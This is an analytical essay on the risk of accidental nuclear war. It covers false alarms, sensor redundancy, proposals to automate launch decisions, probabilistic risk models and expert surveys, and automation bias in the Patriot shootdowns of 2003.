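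Two sensors are still much better than one. Bunn makes a similar point in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* about Sagan's claim that extra guards could make nuclear plants less secure. Sagan's argument shows that planners should think carefully before adding guards, but not that more guards would bring no benefit, a limit Sagan acknowledges. Redundancy helps most when the added part is simple and shares little with the part it checks.

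### Software that nobody can test in a war

In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a Pentagon panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), he explained why nobody could trust the software the plan would need. In most traditional engineering, a small change in conditions has a small effect, so engineers can test some cases and infer the rest. But one changed digit can send a program down a completely different path, and a large program has too many possible states to test them all.

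Programmers usually make software reliable by testing it in realistic conditions and fixing errors as they appear. Parnas had seen debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried military computers in Vietnam. Nobody could test missile defense software realistically before a nuclear attack, and the battle would end before anyone could fix an error. Parnas had seen software cope with partial failures only under four conditions, none of which would hold in a nuclear attack: the failures were predictable from past experience, they were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm.

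Parnas was writing about missile defense, which would have needed much larger programs than a warning system. Borning extended his argument to warning and command systems, where it applies less completely. A warning system runs every day, so its operators soon discover common problems such as false alarms caused by the rising moon. But it must also work when both sides are on high alert. As far as the public knew, the American and Soviet systems had never been on high alert at the same time, and testing them fully would take a series of dangerous crises.

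Some computer scientists thought mathematical proof could replace testing. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft apparently by the artificial intelligence pioneer John McCarthy, argues that no law of computer science prevents even the most complex programs from being verified. Programmers have since proved that some compilers and operating system kernels match their specifications. Borning's main objection still applies, because a proof shows only that a program does what its specification requires, and the specification may be wrong. In 1960 the warning system reported a massive attack with 99.9 percent certainty because nobody had considered the moon when specifying how the system should respond.

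### Why a crisis is more dangerous

In *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War*, Blair (1993) connected these problems to the superpowers' command systems and the pressure to launch quickly. If a government doubts that its forces could survive an attack, it prepares to launch before the warheads land, which leaves less time to discover an error. In testimony that Borning quotes, Blair said the United States was "operationally geared for launch on warning" for this reason. He called the warning system fairly tolerant of faults, but not enough to justify relying on it so heavily. Blair (2014) also described launch on warning as an accident-prone policy that the Soviet Union copied from the United States, although Podvig and Gennady Khromov dispute that the Soviet Union relied on it.

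Blair and Steinbruner, in *The Effects of Warning on Strategic Stability*, point out that safety standards for nuclear forces cover only peacetime operations, not an advanced crisis. A crisis changes how people interpret a warning. If the daily chance of a real attack is one in a million, a joint report from the two independent sensors is as likely to be false as true. If a crisis raises that chance to one in a thousand, the same report is a thousand times more likely to be true than false. Officers would be right to take the report more seriously, but doing so also makes them more likely to act on a false one.

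The sensors also pick up more activity that can be misread in a crisis. Paul Bracken, in *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, describes the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. Together the reports looked like preparations for war, and General Andrew Goodpaster feared that they might set off NATO's war plan, which called for all-out nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In fact, the jets were a flock of swans, the fighters were a small escort for the Syrian president, the bomber had suffered a mechanical failure, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

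Alerts on the two sides can also reinforce each other. One country raises its readiness as a precaution, the other detects this and does the same, and the first takes the response as confirmation of its fears. Bracken compares this to the mobilizations of 1914, which needed no malfunction to spread because each army's preparations gave its neighbors a reason to prepare. Borning therefore treats the American and Soviet forces as a single system, whose parts become more tightly coupled as both sides go on alert.

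The known evidence for such a spiral between nuclear forces is weak. In April 1978, two Soviet missile submarines moved unusually close to the American east coast. The United States raised the alert level at several bomber bases and later dispersed the aircraft, partly to show that it had noticed. The submarines soon withdrew. Pentagon officials said they saw no rise in Soviet readiness during the false alarm of 3 June 1980, although they would not rule out that another could set off a chain reaction. Watching each other's forces can calm a confrontation as well as worsen it. In both cases, political tension was low enough for each side to interpret what it saw calmly.

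### Officers caught every known alarm

The main reply to the pessimists is that no false alarm has ever led to a nuclear launch. Bracken counts about 1,500 false alarms that NORAD and other commands handled safely from 1979 through 1982, and Podvig agrees that the decision-making system worked as intended in every known case. Borning thought that the United States came nowhere near launching its missiles in 1979 or 1980.

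This record is good evidence that a single fault is unlikely to start a war in peacetime. Bracken thought that growing complexity had made such a war less likely, because each new layer brought new checks. He worried about several faults occurring close together during an alert, when commanders have removed some of those checks so that their forces can act faster. Very few of the 1,500 alarms involved such a combination, so they are weak evidence of how often people would catch one.

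When officers catch a false alarm, high reliability theorists can count it as a success and normal accident theorists can call it a near miss. Neither theory predicts how often accidents should occur, so a few decades without one is not enough to show which is right. But if normal accident theorists accept no safety record as evidence against their theory, it cannot be tested. They would do better to predict which conditions make accidents more likely, as Bracken does when he compares peacetime with a full alert.

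### The doomsday machine and the threat left to chance

Deterrence theorists start instead with the problem that a country may not retaliate after an enemy has destroyed it. Its leaders may be dead, and any who survive would gain little by destroying the enemy in return. An enemy who expects the leaders to die or hesitate has less reason to fear attacking.

In his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, the American strategist Herman Kahn imagined an extreme deterrent, the doomsday machine. A computer deep underground would be connected to sensors across the United States. If it detected, say, five nuclear explosions on American territory, the machine would destroy all human life. Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, resistant to accidents and controllable. The machine did well on most of these criteria, because an attacker could not prevent retaliation by negotiating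 or by destroying the machine first.

Kahn rejected the machine because nobody could control it. Even if it made war less likely than any alternative, a single failure would kill too many people. He also meant this as a warning about ordinary deterrence, since governments that relied on threats of total destruction were accepting a milder form of the same tradeoff.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling showed that a threat can work even if it is not certain to be carried out. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his example of two climbers tied together on a mountain. One cannot believably threaten to jump, because he would die too. But he can move closer to the edge, where he might slip, and the other may give in to stop him. A government in a crisis can pressure an opponent in the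 same way, by taking steps that make an unintended war more likely.

Schwartz and Horowitz apply this reasoning to automation. A leader who threatens to start a nuclear war may change his mind, but a computer launches whenever its program requires it, even if launching would be irrational. Handing the decision to a machine can therefore make a threat more believable, including one meant to help an aggressor. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automating the decision, and they warn that such systems would be extremely dangerous.

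One weakness of automation as a form of commitment is that an enemy cannot see whether the leader has kept a way to stop the launch program. In the classic example of commitment, a driver in a game of chicken throws his steering wheel out of the car, and the other driver can see that he can no longer steer. Keeping a way to stop the program makes the threat less believable, but a leader who gives it up cannot stop a mistaken launch.

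Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, expect that the states most afraid of losing their ability to retaliate will be the most willing to accept such risks. A regime that fears a coup may also want automation so that a few trusted people can control its weapons. Horowitz and his colleagues think automation could be useful elsewhere in the system, for example by processing warning data faster to give leaders more time. But systems that follow fixed rules often perform poorly in situations their designers did not foresee, which is also Borning's concern.

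### Proposals for an American automatic response

Some people in the United States have also advocated deciding on a response in advance. Borning describes a proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin to launch about 50 land-based missiles if satellites detected a massive attack. With the response already fixed, the government would only have to confirm that the attack was under way. The missiles could fly unarmed until they received a coded command. Garwin calculated that even if they received a thousand random signals a minute, the risk of a chance launch would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second.

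Borning accepted the calculation but called it misleading, because it covered only one kind of accident. Garwin's plan relied on infrared satellites alone, without waiting for radar to confirm the attack. The Soviet Union would also have seen 50 missiles coming and had no way to know they were unarmed.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019) that hypersonic weapons and hard-to-detect cruise missiles could leave a president six minutes at most to decide how to respond. They wrote that the United States could build forces that can survive a first strike, strike first when intelligence shows that an attack is coming, or place its own missiles close enough to put its enemies under the same time pressure. Their fourth option was an artificial intelligence system that would detect an attack, select from responses the president had chosen in advance, and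 direct the launch.

News coverage made the proposal sound simpler than it was. Matt Field's *Strangelove redux* (2019) summarized it as giving artificial intelligence control over the launch button, which fairly describes the fourth option. But Lowther and McGiffin also wrote that artificial intelligence was "no panacea" and that their main concern was the shrinking time for decisions, not which solution the country chose. They thought a narrow system with limited powers of analysis would be easier to build than a general one that learned, because a computer can't practice nuclear war repeatedly as it can the board game Go.

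Luke O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet*, disputed the threat itself. Russia's new hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile over long distances, so it gives leaders more time. Its nuclear-powered torpedo cannot reach the bomber command in Nebraska and would struggle to get near Washington. Submarine-launched cruise missiles could strike Washington with little warning, but this danger has existed for decades.

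O'Brien also doubted that a computer could understand an attack. A Go program always has the exact position of every piece, but an enemy in a crisis would feed false data to American sensors and then try to destroy them. He preferred mobile command posts, sealed orders for submarine captains, and a presidential plane that could refuel in the air. The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* reaches a similar conclusion from engineering practice and recommends banning artificial intelligence from nuclear command because nobody can provide enough assurance that it is safe.

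Lowther and McGiffin's system would also lack Perimeter's safeguard of waiting for nuclear explosions, because it would respond to missiles still in flight. A convincing false alarm could therefore start a war, and no officer would be in a position to question the alarm.

### When the bargain turns bad

A simple calculation shows how much deterrence automation adds, which can then be weighed against the risk of accidents. Suppose a government has a 70 percent chance of retaliating after a surprise attack, because its leaders might die or hesitate, and automation would raise this to 99 percent. An attacker who cares only about expected gains and losses will strike if the expected gain is greater than the loss from retaliation multiplied by the chance of retaliation. Automation therefore stops only attackers who expect to gain between 70 and 99 percent of what they would lose in retaliation.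 Few gains are that large when the loss is nuclear destruction, except perhaps for a leader who believes that the other side is about to strike anyway.

Suppose automation cuts the yearly chance of an attack from 20 in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000. Assume also that an accidental launch would bring full retaliation, and so harm the government's own country as much as an attack would. Automation then leaves the country worse off if the yearly chance of an accidental launch exceeds 10 in 10,000.

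The limit is lower if everyone's losses count equally. Let the destruction of one country be one unit of harm. Without automation, an attack causes 1.7 units on average, because retaliation follows 70 percent of the time. With automation, an attack causes 1.99 units on average, and an accidental launch causes 2. If x is the number of accidental launches per 10,000 years, the two policies are equally harmful when 20 × 1.7 = 10 × 1.99 + 2x, which makes x about 7.

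| Yearly chance of attack after automation, down from 20 in 10,000 | Highest acceptable accident rate, counting only one's own losses | Highest acceptable accident rate, counting everyone's losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 19 in 10,000 | 16 in 10,000 |
| 10 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 | 7 in 10,000 |
| 19 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | None |

In the last row, automation leaves the world worse off even if it never fails, because it prevents very few attacks and makes retaliation for the rest more certain. The United States may be close to this case, because its submarines at sea would probably survive to retaliate and its enemies presumably know this.

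The attack rates in the table are invented, and real ones cannot be derived from theory alone. But the calculation shows which numbers matter, and that a more certain threat is not automatically worth having. It would also take a long time to learn from experience whether a system's accident rate was acceptable. Suppose the acceptable rate is 10 in 10,000 a year and a government unknowingly builds a system with twice that rate. The system would still have about a 90 percent chance (0.998 to the power of 50) of running for 50 years without an accidental launch.

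## Estimates of how often a false alarm could lead to war

No false alarm has ever led to a nuclear launch, so modelers use a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. They break a possible accident into steps, estimate the chance of each step from past events, and multiply the chances. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, argues that this method can estimate the probability of a nuclear war that has not occurred, although he sees serious difficulties in applying it to deterrence. False alarms are common enough to count, but no leader has launched because of one, so most of the disagreement between estimates is about the chance of that decision.

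### Ninety-eight judgments a year

American command posts held 147 conferences on possible threats in the 18 months that Hart and Goldwater examined, or 98 a year. If a real attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year and would certainly lead to a conference, then a given conference has about 1 chance in 98,000 of concerning a real attack, so an officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would almost always be right.

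Suppose a machine replaces the officers and launches whenever it classifies a warning as real. Even if it never misses an attack and correctly dismisses 99.9 percent of false alarms, it would launch by mistake 98 × 0.001 = 0.098 times a year, or about once a decade. There would be 98 mistaken launches for every justified one. To make mistaken launches no more common than real attacks, the machine would have to misclassify no more than 1 in 98,000 false alarms. To make them ten times rarer than attacks, it would have to misclassify no more than about one in a million.

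It would be very hard to show that a machine was this reliable. To be 95 percent confident that its error rate was below 1 in 98,000, testers would need to see it handle about 294,000 false alarms in a row without a mistake, which would take 3,000 years at 98 a year. They could simulate the alarms, but a simulation contains only the kinds of error its designers have thought of. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) notes that artificial intelligence might reduce false alarms but that there is little real data on nuclear war to train it on.

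The human record has the same limitation. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh 1985), a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, lists the number of conferences NORAD held on possible threats each year from 1977 to 1983. They rose from 43 to 255 a year and totaled 999, and none ended in a launch. Statistically, 999 successes in a row rule out only error rates above about 0.3 percent. At the average of 143 conferences a year, that error rate would mean a serious misjudgment every two or three years. But duty officers who misjudged a threat would still have had to convince their commanders and the president, whereas an error by the machine would launch missiles.

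### What a second sensor adds

Suppose infrared satellites give 50 false alarms a year and radars give 5, each alarm lasts ten minutes, and the errors of the two sensors are independent. A satellite alarm and a radar alarm overlap if they start less than ten minutes apart, so each radar alarm has a 20-minute window in which a satellite alarm could start and overlap it. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the expected number of overlaps is 50 × 5 × 20 / 525,600, or about 0.0095 a year. Requiring both sensors to agree would therefore reduce a machine's false alarms from 50 a year on satellite data alone to about one every 105 years.

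This is a large improvement, but over 50 years there would still be a 38 percent chance of at least one overlap. In practice, joint alarms should be rarer than overlaps, because the two sensors would also have to show similar launch points and targets.

The calculation covers only errors that begin in the sensors, but the faulty chip of June 1980 was downstream of both sensor systems. NORAD officials estimated that computers and communications equipment had two or three faults a year, which better sensors would not prevent. Even if only one in a hundred of these faults produced a convincing picture of an attack, this would happen once every 33 to 50 years, at least twice as often as false alarms from the two sensor systems would overlap.

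In June 1980, officers avoided this common-cause failure by checking the sensors directly. A machine that relied only on NORAD's processed messages would have had nothing to compare them with.

### Early models of coincidence

Marsh used a similar overlap calculation to compare two American policies for launching missiles before any enemy warhead had exploded. The president could launch on a low-confidence warning from a single kind of sensor under the first policy, but would wait for both kinds to agree under the second.

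Marsh counted six threat assessment conferences in six years and treated them as one false alarm a year. With a single sensor, the expected wait for an accidental war was therefore at least one year. It could be much longer, since the alarm would have to last long enough to persuade the president. With two sensors, a second false alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first, leaving three minutes of a 30-minute missile flight to carry out a launch order. The chance of this was 27 / 525,600, so the expected wait was at least 19,467 years. She concluded that under the two-sensor policy the United States would "probably never" launch by accident.

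Her figure is too reassuring, because the alarms she counted included those of November 1979 and June 1980. Neither began in a sensor, and a single fault of that kind can produce false warnings that seem to come from several sensors at once. The count is also uncertain. NORAD's figures show two threat assessment conferences in 1978, but a White House note from that year describes the call of 21 June as the third.

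The result also depends heavily on what counts as a false alarm. Marsh criticized two other modelers, Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey, for counting every conference on a possible threat. Using those conferences in her formula, at 143 a year, would cut the expected wait from 19,467 years to about one. That would be much too short, because her formula treats each alarm as lasting half an hour, while officers usually resolved such alarms within minutes.

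Sennott and Crissey developed their approach further with Michael Wallace in *Accidental Nuclear War* (1986), which concluded that if the superpowers were ready to launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. In their model, the danger comes from alarms that officers cannot resolve before leaders have to decide. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) reused parts of the model. It assumed that the average time officers take to resolve an alarm is between one and six minutes, most likely 3.5, and that the fraction of alarms still unresolved shrinks by the same proportion every minute.

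In a simple model, the risk depends heavily on how much time leaders have to decide. At 143 alarms a year, a 30-day crisis would include about 12. If officers take 3.5 minutes on average to resolve an alarm, the fraction still unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/3.5). With 20 minutes to decide, the chance that at least one of the 12 alarms is still unresolved at the deadline is about 4 percent. With ten minutes it is 50 percent, and with three minutes it is 99 percent. For an apparent attack from a nearby submarine, Barrett and colleagues allowed American leaders at most 5.5 minutes and Russian leaders at most one.

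An unresolved alarm does not always lead to war, because a leader who reaches the deadline without knowing whether the alarm is real can still decide to wait. Wallace and his colleagues also did not estimate how often crises happen.

### A fault tree for inadvertent war

Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate the likelihood of the whole sequence from false alarm to war. They defined inadvertent war as one in which a state wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. They drew a fault tree, a diagram that works backward from an accident to the events that could cause it. The model multiplies the probabilities of events that must all happen together and adds the rates of causes that would each be enough alone.

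On the model's main path, a false alarm must lead to a threat assessment conference, officers must escalate it to a missile attack conference, and the leader must decide to launch. During a crisis, a lesser alarm can also reach the leader if officers fail to resolve it in time. A separate branch covers a terrorist nuclear explosion that one country mistakes for an attack by the other. The model assumes that the Russian system works much like the American one.

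Many of the inputs are ranges, and a computer drew values from them 10,000 times. The false alarm rates come from the American figures for 1977 to 1983. Other inputs are the yearly chance of a crisis between the United States and Russia, set between 0 and 6 percent with 2 percent most likely, and the length of a crisis, set at 13 to 30 days. The average result was a 2 percent chance of inadvertent war per year, and the median was 0.9 percent. Ninety percent of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 percent. If leaders would never believe a warning outside a crisis, the average falls to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent.

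Most of these inputs are based at least partly on past events, but there is almost no evidence for the chance that a leader would launch. Barrett and colleagues started by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For calm periods, they adjusted for one known case, the 1995 Norwegian rocket incident, in which Russia did not launch, and this gives an average launch probability of one in three. They had no case from a crisis, so the average for crises remained one in two.

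Suppose, for illustration, that the two countries together have two serious false alarms a year, officers report one in 60 to the leader, and the leader launches in one out of three of those cases. The yearly risk is 2 × 1/60 × 1/3, or about 1.1 percent. If the leader would launch in only one case out of 300, the risk falls to about 0.01 percent. There is no way to tell from the historical record which of these launch rates is closer to the truth.

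Podvig doubts that the 1995 alarm ever reached Yeltsin. If he is right, the model loses its only example of a leader who held back, and the average chance of a launch in calm periods rises from one in three to one in two. Evidence that the incident was less dangerous than people thought would therefore raise the model's estimate of the risk at this step. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment of the launch decision may be the approach's most obvious weakness, and they advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to specific values.

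In the model, moving both countries' missile submarines far from each other's coasts cuts the median risk from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year, because leaders then have more time to resolve an alarm. This trend is probably more reliable than the headline figure.

Governments do measure the opposite failure, in which a crew does not carry out a genuine order. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes an American military instruction that defines the probability that crews will receive a valid launch message and do everything necessary to act on it. The military can estimate this probability from tests, but no test could show how a president would respond to a false alarm he believed was real.

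Two of the three researchers later became more cautious. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (2018), Baum, de Neufville and Barrett deliberately gave no probability, because an estimate would have required considerable guesswork and would probably have been badly wrong. The paper describes 14 ways in which a nuclear war could begin and lists 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War. Its model has two main branches, one for a state that intends to strike first and one for a state that strikes first believing it is retaliating.

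### False alarms and nuclear war of every kind

Many of the much higher figures for the risk of nuclear war include deliberate attacks and conventional wars that escalate. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, estimated that the chance of a nuclear war over 66 years of history had been more than 50 percent, or slightly more than 1 percent a year if spread evenly. His figure combines the risks from crises, conventional wars, and accidents or misperceptions. Hellman's estimate of roughly 1 percent a year likewise covers every way deterrence between the United States and Russia could fail.

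The largest survey of experts, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), covered 110 specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Participants separately estimated the chance of an inadvertent nuclear detonation by 2030 and the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045, whatever the cause.

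| Estimate | Event | Result | Approximate yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh | Two sensors give false alarms at the same time | Once in 19,467 years or more | 0.005% or less |
| Barrett and colleagues | American or Russian launch because of a false alarm | Mean 2%, median 0.9% a year | 0.9–2% |
| Williams and colleagues, specialists | Inadvertent detonation by 2030 | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | Inadvertent detonation by 2030 | 0.1% | 0.02% |
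| Williams and colleagues, specialists | At least 10 million deaths by 2045, any cause | 5% | 0.25% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | At least 10 million deaths by 2045, any cause | 1% | 0.05% |
| Lundgren | Nuclear war from any cause in 66 years | More than 50% | More than 1% |

Respondents thought a mistaken launch might not become a huge war. The median specialist would triple the forecast of a catastrophe after an inadvertent detonation, which would raise it from 5 percent to 15 percent. Multiplying that by the 1.3 percent chance of such a detonation gives a risk of about 0.2 percent that a catastrophe will follow one before 2030. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of separate questions, but it suggests that false alarms account for a small part of the catastrophe risk that specialists forecast.

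The fault tree would imply about an 11 percent chance of inadvertent war over six years if the risk averaged 2 percent a year. Most specialists gave a much lower figure, although a quarter of them put the chance of an inadvertent detonation by 2030 at 10 percent or more. The survey's median seems more plausible for ordinary years, since a one in three chance of launching is hard to reconcile with what is known of Soviet procedure or an American president's ability to rely on submarines. But the survey measures the opinions of people who know about the same few incidents as the modelers, and nobody can check whether the respondents are good at forecasting nuclear war.

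Older surveys show how unstable such opinions are. In 2005, 79 security experts gave a median estimate of a 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but this does not prove the estimate wrong, because it implied an 80 percent chance of no attack.

More recent work has not settled how often a false alarm could lead to war. An article version of the survey, presented at Harvard Kennedy School in October 2025, gives the same 5 and 1 percent. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops that brought specialists and forecasters together to estimate the chance of escalation in hypothetical situations. The researchers wanted to measure and explain disagreement between the two groups, a more modest aim than predicting a war.

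### How a crisis changes the calculation

A yearly average can hide how unevenly the risk is spread over time. In the fault tree, crises take up an average of less than 14 hours a year but account for about half of the total risk. An hour of crisis is therefore several hundred times as dangerous as an ordinary hour.

This is partly because officers may require less evidence. Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive indications from any two were enough for high confidence. In a severe crisis the intelligence would already point toward war, so a warning from either satellites or radars could be enough. In the earlier example, the satellites and radars together give 55 false alarms a year. If any one of those alarms is enough, convincing false alarms increase from one a century to about one a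 week.

NORAD also worried that sabotage might disable a sensor. According to Blair, it was prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor during a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack. An equipment failure could therefore cause a warning during a crisis, although it would ordinarily reduce the number of warnings.

False alarms may also cluster in time. Suppose half of each sensor's yearly alarms fall in the same tense month, perhaps because both sides are moving forces and testing missiles. The sensors' alarms would then overlap about once in 32 years instead of once in 105, even with the same number of alarms per year. The published models mostly do not account for this, because they treat false alarms as occurring randomly at a constant rate.

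Some changes in a crisis would reduce the danger, since senior officials would be awake and close to their advisers and might have a direct line to the other side. Barrett and colleagues treat only the Cuban missile crisis as a clear example, so there is little evidence of whether these effects outweigh the ones that increase the danger. The models also cover only two countries. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing Risk Nuclear War* (2016) warned that the Chinese military was arguing for an early warning system and for putting its weapons on alert, which would create another source of false alarms.

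### Are near misses evidence of danger or safety?

People who study the same incidents reach opposite conclusions about them. Forden wrote that the United States and Russia had each come close twice to launching because of a false alarm. An opinion article in Warrior Maven argues that such claims are greatly exaggerated because the United States had never held a missile attack conference. A false alarm that ends safely may show that the safeguards work, or that luck has prevented war so far. Sagan calls this problem "the catch 22 of close calls", according to the Hudson Institute's *Decision Time*.

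Counting incidents alone cannot resolve this. Suppose there have been n false alarms in T years and none has led to war. If an analyst initially treats every probability of war per alarm as equally likely, the average estimate after n safe outcomes is 1/(n + 2). Multiplying this by the yearly alarm rate, n/T, gives a yearly risk of n/((n + 2)T), which is close to 1/T when n is large. For the seven years in Marsh's table, six serious alarms give an estimate of 11 percent a year, and 999 lesser ones give 14 percent. Both figures are far too high because seven years is a short record, but they are close to each other because more alarms mean both more chances for disaster and more evidence that people catch them, and these effects almost cancel.

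The fault tree behaves similarly. When Barrett and colleagues assumed fewer false alarms, the estimated risk fell proportionally less than the number of alarms, because the estimate was then based on fewer safe outcomes.

A near miss is more informative when investigators can establish how many safeguards failed and how many remained. By this measure the November 1979 alarm was not very close to war, because officers at several command posts could see that the sensors had detected no missiles. An alarm that both sensors had confirmed would have been much closer. But the count of safeguards often depends on disputed testimony. Baum and colleagues cite a Soviet submarine that American forces tried to bring to the surface during the Cuban missile crisis. In some accounts, its commander ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, stopped him. In others,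 Arkhipov helped to calm the commander, who was never close to firing.

Decades without a war provide only a weak check on the models. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without inadvertent war, from 1975 to 2012, would rule out with 95 percent confidence an average risk above 8 percent a year. Extending the record to 2025 lowers the limit to about 6 percent. Even if the risk were 2 percent every year, the chance of getting through 37 years without such a war would be nearly even.

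### Could survival distort the record?

People can study a long period of peace only if they have survived it, which might make the past look safer than it was. Suppose the yearly risk of war is either 2 percent or 0.1 percent, and both start out equally likely. The chance of 40 years without war is 45 percent at the higher risk and 96 percent at the lower one. By ordinary reasoning, 40 peaceful years reduce the probability that the higher figure is correct from 50 to 32 percent.

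But if a war would have killed everyone who might have studied the record, every researcher would find 40 peaceful years, whichever estimate of the risk was correct. Some people conclude that the record contains no information and the probability should stay at 50 percent. Others answer that survival was more likely at the lower risk, so being alive is evidence for the lower estimate.

This dispute matters most for human extinction, but a war that ended civilization would leave survivors, some of whom could notice it. If one in five potential researchers survived, the probability of the higher risk would fall to 45 percent, even after allowing fully for survival bias. If half survived, it would fall to 39 percent. Decades of peace therefore still count as evidence against the higher risk, though survival bias weakens that evidence.

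This bias is also less likely to remove from the record alarms that reached a leader but didn't lead to a launch. If leaders launched in one case out of three, survivors should still find records of many of the others. The United States has no known case, and the Soviet Union and Russia have only the disputed one of 1995. With so few known cases, alarms that reached a leader could have been common only if leaders almost always launched in response or governments kept the alarms secret. Secrecy is probably the greater problem. According to Barrett and colleagues, NORAD stopped releasing its false alarm rates in the mid-1980s, so their model depends on seven years of American data from before then.

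## Experiments and accidents involving automated weapons

Accidents with other automated weapons and experiments with volunteers offer indirect evidence of how likely people are to act on a false nuclear alarm. Much of this evidence concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. An officer with a strong automation bias would be less likely to reject a false alarm, even with the authority to do so.

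### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air and missile defense system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computer classifies each one by its flight path and other features. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed two allied aircraft and killed three people.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The pilot had just begun to descend when the battery's computer classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The symbol on the screen indicated that it was coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic challenge, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but got no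 reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. Both members of the Tornado's crew died instantly.

In April 2003, a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The system had misclassified the plane as a ballistic missile, according to Hawley's US Army Research Laboratory study, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported the military's conclusion that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command center had all mistaken the plane for an Iraqi missile. Having three groups involved gave no more protection than having one, probably because they all relied on similar information.

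The British investigators listed "autonomous" operation among the causes of the Tornado's loss, meaning that the battery was largely cut off from its headquarters. The crew launched the missile themselves, but the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, described the Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

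Several safeguards failed that night. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighboring battery and could not see the wider airspace. Nobody had loaded the second set of identification codes that all coalition aircraft were using, and the investigators thought the missing communications equipment might have contributed to this. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered weapons from around the world and not just those Iraq was likely to have. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

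US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew, who were the humans in the loop, had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures and rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The Patriot's record also shows that when real attacks are rare, even an accurate machine can have a high share of mistaken engagements. American batteries fired on nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18 percent of their engagements were mistakes. Yet coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, so the Patriots shot down only one flight in 20,500. The share of mistakes was high because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. If Iraq had fired no missiles, every Patriot launch would have been a mistake. Nuclear warning systems have operated since 1960 without a real attack to detect, so any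 retaliation they triggered would also have been a mistake.

### Why the crews trusted the computer

Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, asked for Hawley's study because he was worried about what he called "absolute trust in automation" among Patriot operators. Hawley and his colleagues read the accident reports, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. They concluded that the Army had taught the operators to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question, and that the operators had mostly done so.

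A series of operational tests had already shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers did not fully correct the problem, and crews' training never covered it. The system's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 had increased confidence in it. Over 25 years, engineers had automated more of the work, so the crew's job changed from operating the weapon to supervising it. Training still consisted largely of routine drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in the most important positions. Its own board of inquiry concluded that the Patriot was too deadly a weapon for crews with such limited training.

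This is good evidence of how an organization can teach people to defer to a machine, but weaker evidence that automation bias caused the Tornado's loss. The crew had one minute, no reply from the transponder and almost no outside information, and a more skeptical crew might also have fired. The many friendly aircraft in the sky gave them one general reason for doubt, but their training had not focused on recognizing false alarms.

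Officers responding to a nuclear alert would face time pressure similar to that of the Patriot crews, and they too would depend on computer-processed information. But the officers who handled the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 could check the sensors directly and talk to other command posts, and they could not launch anything themselves. Unlike those officers, the Patriot crews were at war and expecting missiles, and the crew that shot down the Tornado believed one was about to hit them. Their situation was closer to a nuclear alarm in wartime than to one in peacetime. People would presumably be more careful about a nuclear launch because a mistake would do much more harm, but the Patriot cases cannot show how much more careful.

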